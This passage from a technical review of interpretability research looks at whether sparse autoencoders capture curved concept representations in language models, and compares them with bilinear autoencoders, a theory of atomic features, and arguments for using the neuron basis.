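Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B. They found curves for ages, temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. The curves affect the model's behaviour, since moving an activation vector from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly. They then tested five types of SAE. The SAEs spread each curve over a larger set of partly redundant latents, rather than the small fixed group that would ideally span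 it. In the case of years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others indicated the decade.

Someone who read only the first kind might conclude that the model treats years ending in 7 as special. To regroup related latents, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which describes interacting spins, to records of which latents were active together. This recovered the known groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider this kind of regrouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

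### Do the latents mean anything?

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common directions, which contribute most to the variance.

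In real models, nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting weights:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Automated interpretability measures how accurately a language model, after describing a latent, predicts which new texts activate it. Partly random latents also score high, so these tests cannot establish that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the concepts used by the model being studied.

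The results are weaker evidence that the trained latents are meaningless, because the "random" SAE could still learn a lot. In the version that came closest on reconstruction, each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. It could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

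### Latents that are quadratic

If straight directions cut curves into pieces, a modeller could let the latents themselves detect curves. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, do this with latents that are quadratic in the activation vector:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

Here Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix of weights. In the simplest case, zᵢ is (w · x)², the squared position along one direction. Adding two of these gives

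z = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 in their plane, z equals 1 for every day. One latent covers the whole circle. Its value is the same for each day, but an analyst can tell the days apart by plotting w₁ · x against w₂ · x. The eigenvectors of Wᵢ give the axes of this plot and the eigenvalues give their weights, so an analyst can read the latent's geometry from Wᵢ without running any text through the model.

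The decoder does not reconstruct x. It reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of numbers in x. For x = (0.6, 0.8), this is

| | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Each latent is a weighted sum of these products, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the same matrices:

X̂ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

The model is therefore linear in the products, although it is quadratic in x. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, xxᵀ has over a million entries, but training never has to write them out. The squared error expands to

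‖X̂ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

where K contains the inner products between the matrices Wᵢ. A separate penalty encourages each latent to respond strongly to only a few tokens.

Working with products discards the sign of x, because x and −x have the same xxᵀ. If January and July were on opposite sides of a circle and the vector contained nothing else, the model could not distinguish them.

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions. In the atomic version, each latent is the square of one direction. In the composite version, each latent combines a few squares from a shared list. The quadratic version removes this limit. They describe each version as more expressive and less interpretable than the one before, and the results agree. In Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by the composite and then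 the atomic version. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents well, but the quadratic latents typically needed far more, which makes them hard to plot.

In most layers, most versions also had a lower error than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, but this comparison favours the bilinear models. The SAE learned to reconstruct x, but the researchers scored it on xxᵀ, where a small error counts about twice as much. They corrected for the doubling, but the SAE still had not trained for that target. The bilinear models also didn't have to keep all but 32 latents at zero. Since X̂ is generally not the product table of any single vector, a researcher can't put it directly back into the language model to measure how much performance remains. Dooms and colleagues leave experiments that remove latents for future work.

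They also compared models trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, but the spaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. As with rotated factors, an analyst can trust the space to be reproducible but has less reason to trust a name given to one latent.

### The case for staying linear

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can be unstable even if a true set of directions exists. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K out of M directions, that the directions do not overlap too much, and that the data contain many varied examples of every combination of K directions. They prove that no other exact description with M directions is equally sparse, and that any exact description with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them for some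 inputs.

By analogy, someone with a limited vocabulary who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree alone, they would then need that word plus another for "without a pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better.

A second theorem concerns SAEs too small to hold every direction. With the right sparsity, they should find the most common directions first, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. 26–59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

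Some broad latents lost through splitting also returned in larger SAEs. The latent for words beginning with "a", for example, got worse as the SAE grew, then recovered. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

This is good evidence that SAEs find more than the quirks of one dataset, but weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own units. A method can produce the same error every time, as the linear VAE did with the ability tests.

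### Does the method put the directions there?

An SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the language model uses directions, much as factor analysis found "Social Leadership" in random numbers. When the model's representations lie on a circle, the number of latents depends on the SAE's size and sparsity, and is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain much of the instability between runs, since many different sets of latents can cover a curve equally well. It could also explain why changing one latent often steers a model poorly, because moving the vector in a straight line takes it off the curve.

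*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong linear hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts linear methods for the many concepts that a direction approximates well over a useful range.

Some researchers now question whether a second model is necessary. The main argument for SAEs was that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of this, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, and finds that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Neurons also have the advantage of being units the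 network itself uses, so they don't depend on a sparsity penalty chosen by researchers.

Others have made the decoder far more expressive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anyone can read the descriptions, and they helped automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. But because a whole language model turns the words back into a vector, a reader cannot state what any one word contributes. Training also doesn't directly reward accuracy, only how well the second model can reconstruct the vector from the description.
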